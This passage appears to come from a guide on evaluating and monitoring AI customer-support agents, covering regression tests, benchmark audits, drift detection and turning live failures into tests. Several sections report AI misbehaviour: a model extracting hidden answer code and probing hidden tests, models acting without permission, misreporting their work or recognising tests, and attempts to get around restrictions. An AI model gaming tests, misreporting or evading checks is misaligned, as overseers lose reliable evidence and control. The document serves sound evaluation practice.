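Some of the 14 changes may be random. If 40 of the tasks each have a 90% chance of passing with either version, about seven of them would change result between two runs of the same version. Repeated runs show which changes last. If the old version passes a task five times out of five and the new one fails it five times out of five, the new version is almost certainly worse at that task. But running 200 tasks five times provides less information than running 1,000 different tasks once, because customers will ask for things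 that none of the 200 cover.

### Reading what changed

Reviewers need to read 14 pairs of traces. At five minutes per trace, that takes 2 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 400. Arize suggests showing the two runs side by side, lined up at important moments such as tool calls and errors. Reviewers shouldn't know which version produced which trace, because they may expect the new one to be better.

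Suppose reviewers read the four losses. In the first, the judge rejected a correct quotation from the policy. In the second, the order search timed out. In the third, the agent asked for an order number that the customer had already given. In the fourth, the agent opened the wrong order and gave the customer someone else's address.

The address leak is reason enough to hold the release, even though ten tasks improved. No check covered the leak, so the automated scoring recorded it only as another failed task. The engineers should write a check for it and run it on all 400 traces, because the agent may have disclosed an address in a run that passed.

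The ten gains need the same scrutiny. If three of them turned out to be refunds to customers who didn't deserve one, correcting their scores would halve the overall gain to 1.5 points.

Reviewers should also look at the tasks whose results didn't change. The six that both versions failed may be faulty, and reviewers need to investigate them only once. Of the 180 that both versions passed, reviewers should read a few chosen at random, because both versions can break a rule that no check covers.

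### When the test produces the gain or the loss

According to Arize, Buleandra was about to send Anthropic's researchers a result showing that a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on tasks for a data-analysis agent. When he read the traces, he saw that the newer model often added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which restricts how many rows a query returns. This happened to avoid a fault in the test software. After he repaired the fault, much of the gain disappeared, though Arize doesn't give the final figure.

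Scores can also be far too low. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains why Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing scientific papers, rose from 42% to 95%. Running the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, instead of the CORE-Bench developers' standard software raised its score from 42% to 78%, so most of the increase was unrelated to grading.

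The other 17 points came from checking answers by hand. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, reported the grading errors, and the benchmark's developers spent three days validating them. They had originally run each task three times and calculated an acceptable range for the answer. This failed for some tasks that give the same result every time, because the check rejected tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The developers read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and accepted them all. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

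When the developers created the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and these errors were much harder to notice. They became obvious once an agent could solve tasks correctly in ways the developers hadn't expected. A check that worked for a weaker agent may therefore be too strict for a better one.

The 95% fairly describes what Opus 4.5 achieved, but it isn't a fair basis for comparing models. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the model's score as 77.78%, with 95.5% after manual validation in brackets, and gives no manually validated scores for the other entries. Comparing the 95.5% with those entries would give only Opus 4.5 the benefit of regrading. A team comparing two versions should apply every correction to both.

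The developers also found that the effect of changing the software varied by model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard software but 42% in Claude Code. If a team changes both the model and the software around it in one release, it can't tell which change affected the score unless it also tests them separately.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects and uses fixed tests to accept or reject each repair. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant models were reaching their limits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what people found when they examined the remaining failures.

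OpenAI chose problems for human review by having its o3 model attempt them 64 times and selecting the 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team verified every fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 problems faulty. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Another problem's tests covered three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.

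The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If they were impossible to pass, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so the best models may have had little room to improve. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, which shows how easily people miss such faults until they see capable models fail.

Some of the passes were also suspect, because the models may have seen the problems in training. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem, while a judge model looked for details they could know only from training. A second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some problems. Researchers read only a small selection, the strongest examples that they published.

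OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When it audited that test, it gave models a larger part of the work, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways:

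| Reviewers | What they did | Tasks judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | Agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, then the researcher decided | 200 (27.4%) |
| Five engineers per task | Each judged the task before seeing the automated analysis | 249 (34.1%) |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken and no longer recommends it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

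The two methods differed most on tests too weak to catch incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents with the researcher. When a weak test lets an incomplete repair pass, there is no failure to investigate.

OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 are also broken, and the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%. A support team can divide the work the same way, with a model making the shortlist and people deciding, as long as people also read an audit sample.

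### Three scores for one model

A score can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed a task without doing it as instructed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

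| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every pass as genuine gives the figure of over 270 hours, far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Identifying the cheating reduces it to 11.3 hours under the standard rule. That is too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, and it may be too high if METR missed some cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend for its view that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

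Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a release decision, because the company cares about what the agent will do, not what it could have done. The team should write this rule down before the test, then report how many runs it affected and find out why the agent cheated. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Flaws in a test can also lower an honest agent's score or raise the score of one that hasn't solved the task. Anthropic reports that the instructions for some of METR's tasks once set a score for agents to reach, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions failed. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading change histories left over from earlier runs.

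### How laboratories make the decision

OpenAI reports a similar combination of repeated tests, comparison with an earlier model and human decisions. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it reran attacks that had worked in earlier testing and used automated attackers to search for new ones. It also ran new alignment tests, which examine whether a model stays within the limits people set, and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI concluded that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

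Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, but sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

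The case resembles the 200-task comparison, in which one serious loss outweighs several gains. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't name them. Without the evaluations' names and results, outsiders can't tell how large the losses were or how much depended on people reading traces.

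A developer may release a version that does worse than an earlier one in some respects. OpenAI did so with the two models covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

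GPT-6.1 Astra also had trouble reporting its work accurately, so the type of failure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI released only one of the two models. The problem may have been less severe in GPT-6.2, or the company may have weighed it differently. This uncertainty is a good reason for a team to record why it made each exception and how large a loss it accepted.

A stable score may also be weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less in tests, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

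*OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, summarises a December 2026 post in which OpenAI describes three sources of evidence about its models. Fixed tests compare model generations and catch regressions, monitoring shows how models behave in real use, and agents acting as adversarial auditors search for new failures. The auditors' findings don't show how often a failure happens in practice, so they can't replace a random sample of real work.

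OpenAI also deploys models in stages, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and accepts that demanding stronger evidence will slow releases.

### Starting with a small share of traffic

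A support team can do something similar on a smaller scale by giving the new version 5% of its traffic, or 500 conversations a week. Software should assign customers to the two versions at random and keep each customer on the same one. A new version that received only simple requests would look better than it is.

A test this small can detect only a large increase in failures. The judge normally flags 14.9% of conversations, and with 500 conversations on one version and 9,500 on the other, chance alone often produces a difference of up to about 3 points. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the new version's true failure rate would have to rise from 7% to between 11% and 12% before the increase was clearly detectable from the flags. If the new version received 20% of traffic, a rise of about 2.5 points would be enough.

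The judge may also make different mistakes on the new version, so people should read a random sample of its conversations. Sixty reviews are too few to measure the failure rate well, but they give a 95% chance of seeing a given type of failure at least once if it occurs in 5% of conversations.

The team should decide before the launch what would make it switch back to the old version. It should end the trial immediately if the agent pays the wrong person, but if the flag rate rises, a reviewer should read the traces first. Switching back protects the next customer but doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, so during the trial a person should have to approve refunds above a limit well below the usual one. Once the new version handles all the traffic, the team can no longer compare it side by side with the old one and has to judge it by changes over time.

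## Monitoring live agents and returning failures to the test set

The support team's weekly figures may get worse because the agent fails more often, customers ask about different things, or the judge scores differently. Software can detect the change quickly, and people then have to find the cause.

### What to score and how soon

Checks that can prevent harm have to run during the conversation. The refund tool compares the payer with the recipient before it pays, and the distress judge checks each message as it arrives. When a conversation ends, code should compare the agent's promises with the database within minutes, so the company can correct a missing refund before the customer notices. The policy judge can score the day's conversations overnight, and scoring a sample is enough for tone.

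Langfuse (2026), which sells software for recording and evaluating agents' runs, recommends checking live conversations for swearing or intense frustration. Most frustrated customers don't swear, so the check misses them, but the conversations it flags are worth reading.

In a worked example of a support agent, Langfuse also checks every sent reply for statements that could damage the company's reputation. These checks have never flagged anything, which could mean the agent hasn't made such statements or the checks don't work, so a team should test such checks regularly on planted failures. The team should also confirm that the number of scored conversations matches the number that took place, because a judge that times out on long conversations will report fewer flags.

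### Late outcomes and sparse feedback

Later events can supply some of the evidence missing when a live conversation ends. A customer may reopen the ticket, dispute a charge or contact the company again about the same order.

To compare weeks fairly, the team has to give each one the same amount of time for these events to happen. Suppose customers eventually reopen 4% of tickets, half of them after more than three days. The latest week will look better than earlier ones because many of its customers haven't come back yet. The share reopened within seven days is a fair measure, but the team can calculate it only after those seven days have passed.

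Ticket status doesn't prove whether an agent succeeded. A customer may reopen a ticket to ask a new question, and a closed ticket may not have been resolved. Langfuse's example includes an "abandoned" category for customers who give up without asking for a human. Without that category, a fall in requests for a human could just mean that more customers are giving up.

Ratings have similar problems. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and users rarely explain what went wrong. Suppose customers rate 10% of failed conversations and 2% of the others. The example company would receive 256 ratings a week, and 27% of them would be about failed conversations, although only 7% of all conversations failed.

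Some product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed add a menu of likely reasons to the usual thumbs up or down. The support team could include "I didn't get my refund" in its menu, and code can immediately check that claim against the payments database.

### Detecting a rise from 7% to 9%

Suppose the agent's true failure rate rises from 7% to 9%, which means 200 more failed conversations a week. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the judge's flag rate rises from 14.9% to

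0.80 × 9% + 0.10 × 91% = 16.3%

The rise looks very different depending on how the team measures it:

| Measure | Last week | This week | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags on 10,000 conversations | 14.9% | 16.3% | 2.7 standard errors |
| Judge's flags on a sample of 1,000 | 14.9% | 16.3% | 0.9 standard errors |
| Best use of 300 human reviews | 7% | 9% | 1.4 standard errors |

If the team sets the alarm at two standard errors, the judge's flags on all the traffic will trigger it about three times in four, while the human reviews will trigger it about one time in four. The judge makes far more mistakes than the reviewers, but it can still detect a change if it makes them at the same rate in both weeks. This is a good reason to score every conversation.

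The rise grows to about 3.7 standard errors when the team compares this week with the average of the previous 12 weeks instead of with last week alone. The team should also keep a fixed reference period, because if quality declines a little each week, a moving average will decline with it.

Watching many figures produces false alarms. If the team watches 20 ticket categories separately and raises an alarm at two standard errors, it has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in any given week. At three standard errors, the chance is about 3%. Real weeks also vary more than standard errors predict, because one outage can spoil hundreds of conversations. The team should check how much each category normally varies before setting its threshold. Langfuse likewise recommends comparing a category with its own history instead of relying on one overall rate.

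### Telling agent, traffic and judge apart

A flag rate of 16.3% has at least four possible explanations:

| What changed | True failure rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails more often | 9% | 44% |
| More customers bring difficult requests | 9% | 44% |
| The judge wrongly flags more good conversations | 7% | 34% |
| The judge catches failures it used to miss | 7% | 43% |

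Before the rise, 38% of flags were correct. The team can separate these explanations with three checks.

The judge rescores the 200 labelled traces from its test, using the same evidence as before. It originally flagged 32 of the 40 failures. If it now flags all 40, the judge has improved, and that alone would raise the flag rate to 16.3%.

The labelled set is too small to show that the judge has become slightly stricter. A fall in specificity from 90% to 88.5% would also raise the flag rate to 16.3%, but would add only two or three false flags among the 160 good traces. Rescoring 2,000 archived conversations would produce about 28 more flags than before. These conversations don't need labels, because the team only wants to know whether the judge's verdicts have changed.

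Comparing the traffic mix between periods helps explain a rise in the failure rate, because a change in the mix can raise the rate by itself. Suppose 10% of conversations are about subscriptions, where the agent fails 25% of the time, and the rest are about orders, where it fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 7%. If subscriptions grow to 20% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 9%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of work.

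To check for this, the team applies this week's flag rate in each category to last week's mix. The result is 14.9%, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. Customers are still getting worse service, but undoing the latest release won't help them. The engineers need to improve how the agent handles subscriptions.

Old traces can't show how the judge handles the agent's new replies, so reviewers should read a random sample of the new flags. In a sample of 240 from this week, they can expect to confirm about 44% if the agent got worse and about 34% if the judge became too strict. The standard error is about three points, so they can usually tell the two apart. The same reviewers could easily have missed the rise itself.

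If the judge and the mix are unchanged and reviewers confirm more of the flags, the agent is the likely cause. The team should rerun the regression suite and list everything that changed around the agent, including its tools, the policy documents and the supplier's model. Two causes can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out another.

### Three faults that looked like one

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

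| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes affected different sessions at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

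The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. The instruction to write less had caused no measured loss in several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

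An overall failure rate can hide a fault like the idle-session bug. Suppose a fault affects 5% of the support team's conversations and triples their failure rate to 21%. The overall flag rate rises by only half a point, about one standard error. Among the 500 affected conversations, it rises from 14.9% to 24.7%, almost four standard errors. The team can see this larger rise only if it has recorded what those conversations have in common, so each trace should include the software version, the model, the tools used and any long pauses.

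Anthropic says more of its staff will now use the public version, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions). It will also add waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. In this account, Anthropic is frank about what the tests missed but doesn't say how many users each fault affected.

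### When a person should step in

The team should decide in advance how quickly people respond to each signal:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person, leaked personal data or a customer in danger | A person responds immediately and blocks further actions of that kind |
| A promised refund missing from the database | A person checks and corrects it the same day |
| A flag rate well above its normal range | The team checks the judge, traffic and agent within a day or two |
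| Ordinary flags, the audit sample and unusual traces | Reviewers read them every week |
| A confirmed rise in failures that began with a release | The team returns to the previous version |

Returning to an old version of the agent helps only if a recent change caused the failures. The old version also has to work with the current tools and policies, or it may, for example, quote a refund deadline that no longer applies.

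OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations and built a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether it should continue.

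Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays weren't exact, because the model doesn't always repeat the same action. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

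A support team can pause its agent in the same way, but customers can't judge whether it should continue. The alert should go to a named employee on duty, with the trace and the reason for the alert.

### Privacy when people read real conversations

Support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes details of illness or debt. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial company Nubank protects this information. Software removes or masks direct identifiers and sensitive financial fields before the conversations enter an evaluation dataset. Access to conversation logs and datasets depends on an employee's role, expires after a set time and is recorded. Nubank's contracts forbid outside model suppliers to train on the data.

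Masking can also hide the failure. If software replaces every name with "[name]", a reviewer can't see that the agent sent one customer's refund to another. Consistent labels such as "Customer A" and "Customer B" preserve the difference. Code can check identities by comparing the real records and show the reviewer only whether they matched.

A conversation that becomes a test task may stay in the test set for years, so the engineer should rebuild it with an invented customer and keep only the details that caused the failure.

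### From a live failure to a test

Suppose a customer complains that the company charged her for a subscription after the agent said it was cancelled. The judge had passed the conversation. The team then takes these steps:

1. Confirm the failure. A reviewer reads the trace next to the subscription record. The tool had replied "pause scheduled", and the agent told the customer that it had cancelled the subscription.

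2. Name its type. The agent claimed an action that had not happened, which was the most common failure in the team's first reading. Software finds 40 other conversations with the same tool reply, and reviewers confirm the failure in 26 of them.

3. Add a test that reproduces it. An engineer creates an invented customer with an active subscription and makes the tool give the same reply. The current agent has to fail this test at least sometimes. If it fails one run in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing the failure at least once.

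4. Correct the rubric or the judge. The judge never received the subscription record, so the engineers add it to the judge's input and test the judge again.

5. Fix the agent. The engineers make one change, such as rewriting the tool's reply as "NOT cancelled: pause scheduled".

6. Rerun the new test and the whole regression suite, several times each.

7. Try cases the engineers haven't seen. Before work on the fix began, a reviewer had set aside ten of the 26 similar failures. If the agent passes tests built from the other 16 but only half of those built from these ten, the fix is too narrow.

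Once engineers have used these ten cases to improve the fix, the team needs newer failures to test it with, as it did for the judge's final test. Otherwise, the agent will gradually get better at the team's tests without getting much better for customers.

The correction in step 4 also affects monitoring. The new judge will flag more conversations because it has better evidence, so the team should rescore some earlier weeks before comparing them with the current one. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper from Nubank, sets a similar rule for testing new versions before release, requiring any new check to score the existing agent's conversations too.

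The simulated customer in a test should behave like a real one, because a high score against unusually cooperative customers is weak evidence of live performance. In *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026), two speakers from the ride-hailing company Lyft describe an early offline evaluation that its support agent passed more than 90% of the time. The model playing the customer had explained its problems patiently and politely, while real users were often frustrated and impatient. Scores fell after Lyft trained the simulator on its users' language, though the speakers don't say by how much.

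Lyft's reviewers read and label real traces in an annotation queue. The traces can then become offline test cases, and the labels help the team check its judges. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the evaluation software while product teams and experts write most of the tasks. At the invented company, the support employee who confirmed the failed cancellation could draft the test.

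### Why results often lead to no change

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap*, published in April 2026, and 17 of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

One reason was that the results were ambiguous. Even with a precise score, developers couldn't always tell what had caused a problem. When a user told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, the developers didn't know whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of its replies or the whole interaction.

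Nobody had decided what a bad result would mean. One practitioner asked colleagues what they would do with a score of 0.5 for how well answers matched their sources. The best answer was that they would monitor trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. "We're collecting data without a plan for what we're going to do with it," the practitioner said. Colleagues also found it easy to ignore findings that arrived late in development, because they wanted to launch first and deal with problems later.

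Lyft had similar difficulties. Ung and Sharma say that scores change nothing if they don't affect a decision, if people don't trust them or if nobody is responsible for acting on them. Lyft's early judges gave general scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and engineers didn't know what to do with a 0.5. The company now works with experts to define success and failure for each task. For example, an agent fails if it keeps explaining when it should pass the customer to a person, or if it passes the customer on before trying a suitable explanation.

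Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the response before building a check. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how to detect it and what the team can adjust. They also suggest changing one thing at a time, holding short weekly meetings to interpret results, and logging every change with its date, effect and whether the team kept it.

These recommendations are sensible but untested. They come from practices the interviewees described, not from a comparison of teams with and without those practices. The interviews also date from early 2025, although Lyft's account suggests the problem has continued.

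An engineer could act on a line in the support team's weekly report such as "26 false cancellation claims, caused by the wording of the pause tool's reply, Maria to fix by Friday."

### What Nubank measured

Nubank's card-delivery agent answers questions about missing cards and can order replacements. Gupta and colleagues describe the company's fast loop, in which failures in offline tests lead to immediate corrections, and its slow loop, in which live results reveal problems those tests missed. Nubank compared ten new versions with an older system, starting each new version at 1% of traffic.

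The best version raised customer satisfaction by 37 points and the self-service rate, the share of customers who didn't need a human, by 29 percentage points. The satisfaction score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it, so it can range from −100 to 100. The agent still scored 10 points below Nubank's expert staff. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases to people, so it needs to watch both measures.

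The old system could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, so part of the gain must come from new abilities, such as replacing a card. The figures don't show how much came from better evaluation.

The judges were useful but not especially accurate. Measured against labels from three analysts, four judges were right 73% to 89% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have been right 51% to 78% of the time. The 89% comes from only about 27 test cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 72% and 96%. The paper gives the 89% an interval of zero width because the researchers measured only how much the result varied between repeated experiments.

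Even so, versions that did better offline generally did better with customers. Two versions whose offline failure rates fell by 20 to 25 points had the largest gains in satisfaction, while one that barely improved offline also barely improved live. However, new tools may have improved both offline results and satisfaction, and Nubank used the judges' scores to exclude unpromising versions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judges can predict the effect of a small change in wording.

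In the later paper, Alcobaça and colleagues ran the same judges on real and simulated conversations from four released versions of the agent. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, but four versions are too few to establish how reliable the simulation is. Nubank reports that simulation made its development, testing and release cycle 4.8 times faster.

Nubank also used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for its card-management agent. In a live test, the new model raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points without a statistically significant change in satisfaction. But the simulator generates the tools' replies instead of calling the tools, so it can't reveal faults in the real systems behind them. In the earlier paper, the self-service rate of another Nubank agent fell by 1.5 percentage points, and the company attributes the drop to failed requests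 to the model.

### Checking that the loop works

A few simple measures show whether monitoring leads to improvements:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first reported by customers | Confirmed failures that a customer reported before any check or reviewer found them, divided by all confirmed failures | The share also falls when customers stop complaining |
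| Time from failure to test | Median number of days from the first known occurrence to a working test | Failures that never become tests drop out of the median |
| Overturned verdicts | Share of the judge's flags, and separately of its passes, that reviewers reject | A combined figure depends on which cases people read |

If customers were the first to report 12 of the 91 failures confirmed in a week (13%), the team should read those 12 closely, because its own checks missed them or found them too late. Measuring separately how long a failure goes unnoticed and how long the team then takes to add a test for it shows whether the team needs better detection or more engineering time. The team should also list the failures that have no test yet, with the age of each.

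The share of the judge's verdicts that reviewers overturn needs the most care, because it depends on the mix of flagged and passed conversations they review. With 240 flagged conversations and 60 passed ones, they will overturn about half of the verdicts. With 120 and 180, they will overturn about a quarter, even with the same judge. Reported separately, the shares are about 62% of flags and 1.6% of passes under either split. A rise in the first means reviewers are spending more time on false alarms, while a rise in the second means more failures are reaching customers unnoticed.
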